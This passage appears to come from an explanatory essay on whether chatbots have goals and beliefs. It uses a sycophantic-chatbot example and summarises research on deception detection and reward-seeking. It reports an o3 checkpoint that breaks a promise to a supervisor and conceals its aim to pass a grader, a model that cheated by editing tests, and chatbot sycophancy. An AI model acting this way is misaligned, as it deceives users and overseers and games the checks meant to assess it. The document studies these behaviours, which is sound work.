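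| She hides her opinion and asks how tall he was, but mentions that she has printed 200 T-shirts making fun of his height | It says he was short, or avoids the question | It gives his real height |

A chatbot that follows every change of mind fits both explanations, so this behavior alone gives Ida no reason to prefer one. The other two cases separate what Ida says from what would please her. Her request for criticism does this just as the quiz request does in the Canberra example. When she mentions the T-shirts, she states no opinion, but the answer she hopes for is easy to guess.

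Both explanations can be stretched to fit any result. If Ida asks for criticism and the chatbot praises her essay, someone who thinks its goal is to please her can say it guessed that she secretly wanted praise. If it corrects her, someone who favors the mechanistic explanation can say the word "criticism" made critical sentences more probable. Ida could test the mechanistic explanation by submitting an essay without mistakes and asking for criticism again. A chatbot that only reacts to the word should invent faults, while one that wants to please her and understands that false corrections would lose her points should say the essay is fine.

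### Vague and specific mechanisms

People who reject talk of goals often say that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) object that this can explain any answer after the fact but doesn't help predict which answer the model will give. They compare it to explaining everything people do as matter in motion. A claim that a model has a mental ability is easier to prove wrong. If a model passes one test of working out what somebody else believes because it has that general ability, it should pass other such tests too.

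A skeptic could reply that next-token prediction does imply that models will fail when someone slightly rewords a familiar problem. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from the narrower hypothesis that models match superficial patterns. A model could also have learned to reason because reasoning helps it predict text.

They are right about this, but it also means that people can use a specific mechanism to predict a model's behavior, sometimes better than they could from a goal. Two of their own examples show this. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a knowledgeable assistant that wants to help would not expect this mistake, but someone who knows about tokens might.

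The other example is an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is supposed to operate on his injured son says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even to versions in which the mother had died in the crash. Anyone who knew how common the original riddle is in training text could have predicted this mistake. The mistake doesn't show that the models can't reason, since people make similar ones. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah's Ark.

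For ordinary requests, asking what a helpful assistant would do is a quick and usually good enough way to predict a chatbot's response. Specific facts about how the chatbot works are worth using where they apply. The statement "It's only predicting the next token" doesn't help with either kind of prediction.

### Taking "wants" and "believes" literally

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) accepts saying that machines want or believe things as harmless shorthand, as long as nobody means it literally. We say that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed, but nobody tries to correct the watch by talking to it. He thinks the shorthand is riskier with language models because telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its answers, which makes it tempting to take the words literally.

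Shanahan imagines Alice asking both her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice will hear his answer, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could look at a map. The model inside the chatbot predicts which words are likely to follow the question. In his view, this doesn't amount to knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that it knows "that twinkle twinkle little". He allows that a larger system built around a model could in principle have beliefs, but only if it had ways to check its words against the world.

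Some evidence suggests that predicting a sequence can teach a model about what the sequence describes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A second program used the model's internal activity to identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers can also edit such activity, as if a piece had changed color, and check whether the model's moves change to match. Today's chatbots can also search the web and examine pictures, so Shanahan's argument about a simple question-answering system applies less directly to them, though his warning against taking every mental word literally still makes sense.

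But a model can keep track of a board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system has desires only if its behavior is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it, and slight changes to a question can make a language model behave very differently. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess with you has no interest in the poem you requested yesterday. Or the model might have a single stable goal behind all its different answers, such as pleasing the user, and often say things it doesn't believe.

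If the second reply is right, Ida's sycophantic chatbot has a settled view of Napoleon's height and conceals it whenever the truth might disappoint her, which makes it close to a chatbot with a hidden aim. Goldstein and Levinstein offer this as a possibility, without evidence that any model works this way. In the published version (2026), they still call the data inconclusive on whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a firmer conclusion about language agents, which use a language model to form plans and act on them. It argues that many philosophical accounts of belief and desire imply that such agents can have both.

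### Machines, roles and minimal agents

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares three views of what users are talking to. On the first, language models are mindless machines, and any description of them in mental terms is a mistake. A common argument for this view is that the algorithm already explains everything the model does. Shevlin replies that almost any complicated system has several correct explanations at different levels. For example, scientists can explain how a person senses cold by its purpose, by the comparison of signals from warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves involved, and none of these explanations rules out the others. Shevlin also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, which contains much the same reply, so the two papers are not independent support for it.

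On the second view, a chatbot plays a role, and we can talk about its character's beliefs as we would those of a character in a novel. This view works well for some of the strangest things chatbots say. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude has no body, so it makes sense to see this as something its character would say.

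Shevlin objects that roleplay normally needs an actor. We can predict a character on stage because a real person with real intentions is playing the part. If nobody is playing the chatbot's part, he asks, why does it stay in character while it searches the web, takes in new information and works with other systems? One possible answer is the proposal by Marks and colleagues, described earlier, that text prediction teaches a model many characters and later training selects one. That would explain the consistency without an actor. But the character's goals would still guide what the system does, so users trying to predict it would find it hard to distinguish from a system with goals.

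The third view, which Shevlin finds promising, is that language models are minimal agents with something like beliefs and desires and perhaps little else. He argues that belief is a "shallow" concept, meaning that we ascribe beliefs mainly because of what somebody does, whereas nausea is a "deep" one because it depends on having a particular kind of body. To the objection that a chess computer would then have beliefs too, Shevlin answers that its belief-like states concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost every subject and can combine in new ways. He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence. To predict what the chatbot will say, Ida then doesn't have to decide whether it truly believes that Napoleon was of average height. She can test how much pressure it takes to change its answer, and whether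 a good biography changes it more than her disappointment does.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain why looking inside the model may not settle the matter. Researchers look for beliefs with probes, small programs like the one that read the Othello board. They train a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. But people also act on things they merely accept. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief should depend on evidence and stay the same from one situation to another, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. If a probe indicates that a model represents "Napoleon was short" as true, that doesn't show whether the model believes the statement or merely accepts it.

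Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with a model's behavior in many different conversations. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the user's request, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. If Ida's chatbot gives Napoleon's real height in every new conversation but calls him short whenever she mentions her T-shirts, it has at most accepted her view for those conversations. This is only a research proposal, and they acknowledge the difficulty that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed.

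### Why it is hard to call a model deceptive

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind define strategic deception, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish something. This definition takes the intentional stance, because to apply it we have to say what the model believes, what it wants the other person to believe, and what it hopes to gain. Researchers can avoid this by counting only false statements, but then they can't tell deception from honest mistakes.

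Smith and his colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just the same when the owner is obviously skeptical, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. Ida could try something similar by telling the chatbot that she doesn't trust its compliments and seeing whether it changes its approach. The researchers don't count ordinary sycophancy as strategic deception. They expect developers to be able to measure sycophancy and reduce it with further training, whereas a strategic deceiver might try to defeat the measurement.

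Beliefs, desires and actions form the "intentional triad". If we know two of the three, we can often work out the third. We can fairly safely assume that an animal wants food, safety and a mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. This is much harder with a language model, because each part of the triad is uncertain.

Researchers disagree about what a model wants, if it wants anything. Saying that it wants to reduce its training error doesn't help much, just as saying that a particular animal wants to spread its genes doesn't tell us what that animal is thinking about.

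A model's beliefs can also change with a few words of instruction. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. But when they gave Gemini other invented roles, such as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, it nearly always dropped the role once told it could stop roleplaying. They conclude that an instruction can either change what a model believes or only start a roleplay. Gemini may therefore be no more deceptive than an actor when it says something false as the agent.

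Finally, a chatbot's actions are difficult to separate from its words. The best evidence that a person is lying is that they act against what they say. When a chatbot that only talks contradicts itself, we can't tell which statement it believes. A system that edits files or makes purchases provides better evidence, because we can compare what it does with what it says.

One of their cases shows how easily a reply can look like a lie. A user asked Google's Gemma a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help create a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with one letter. Gemma chose a wrong letter. A test that scored only the letter would have counted this as deception, but Gemma often went on to explain that it had chosen that answer to disrupt the user's plan, which someone trying to fool the user would not have done.

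### Giving a model a belief to find out its goal

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a model a belief, observe what it does, and infer its goal.

They study models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell which of these the model learned. Ida's chatbot raises the same problem. It might praise her essay to please her, or it might do so because it expects praise to score well.

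Telling a model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because some models recognized the test and sided with the user, expecting graders to reward that. So Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. The documents describe what the grader and another authority prefer, but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so that the models have no behavior to copy.

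The method needs two copies of a model. For example, one copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then write programs in which either kind would work, and the researchers calculate:

gap = share using double marks when the grader prefers them − share using double marks when the leadership prefers them

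A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The second authority is necessary because models generalize from one authority to another. In an earlier attempt, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that European law favored a certain style, but it generalized that preference to the leadership.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already favored the grader and that this version had learned its new goal least well. That explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the method is better at showing how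 a model has changed than at identifying its strongest goal. The method did detect a large change in a version that learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained it on programming tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original.

The main experiment used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different times during a capabilities training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

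The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete its assignment only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% |
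| Late copy | 87% | 9% |

We can express the effect of the belief as a ratio of odds:

early copy: (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 2

late copy: (0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68

In a second task, which tempts the model to falsify a report, the late copy was again far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late copy recalls that the leadership forbids lying, concludes that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decides to make the promise and break it. It doesn't tell the user, so its aim of passing the tests stays hidden.

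Knowing about the training helped the researchers predict which goal the late copy would develop, and knowing that goal helps predict what the copy will do when its beliefs change. The researchers expected the late copy to be more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader because, in reinforcement learning, paying attention to the grader is a good way to get high scores on almost any task. If the copy only had a habit of finishing tasks, it should have broken its promise about equally often under both beliefs. The goal of doing what it thinks the grader rewards predicts the large difference.

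These results have several limitations. Models don't always adopt implanted beliefs, especially implausible ones, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also points out. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the documents during some tasks, so a small gap may only mean that the model didn't recall the belief. The extra training could also have changed the models in other ways. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the copies were not the finished o3 that people used. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model could seek reward when it writes code and behave differently in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

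### "It's only a program"

Suppose Ida's brother Jonas says that a chatbot can't have a hidden aim because it is only a program. Day and the late copy of o3 were only programs too. His argument works only if explaining behavior by programming rules out explaining it by goals. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people who argue this way need to explain why the argument applies to language models but not to humans, whose behavior may also have a complete explanation in terms of cells and chemistry.

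A hidden aim doesn't require consciousness, so Jonas couldn't rule one out by answering that humans are conscious and programs aren't, even if that is true. He could also say that any goals really belong to the company. This fits a chatbot that a firm has instructed to sell its services, although the customer still doesn't know about the aim. But it fits the late copy of o3 poorly, because that copy broke its promise most often when it believed that the company's leadership wanted honesty.

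Jonas may still be right that his chatbot has no hidden aim, but he needs evidence about that chatbot, such as how the company trained it and what the company gains from its answers. He can also try Ida's tests by asking the same question in new conversations, with and without a hint about the answer he wants. If the answers follow the hints, he has found sycophancy, though not necessarily deception. If they don't, he has some evidence that his hints don't sway the chatbot, but one that recommends its maker's products to everybody would also pass this test.
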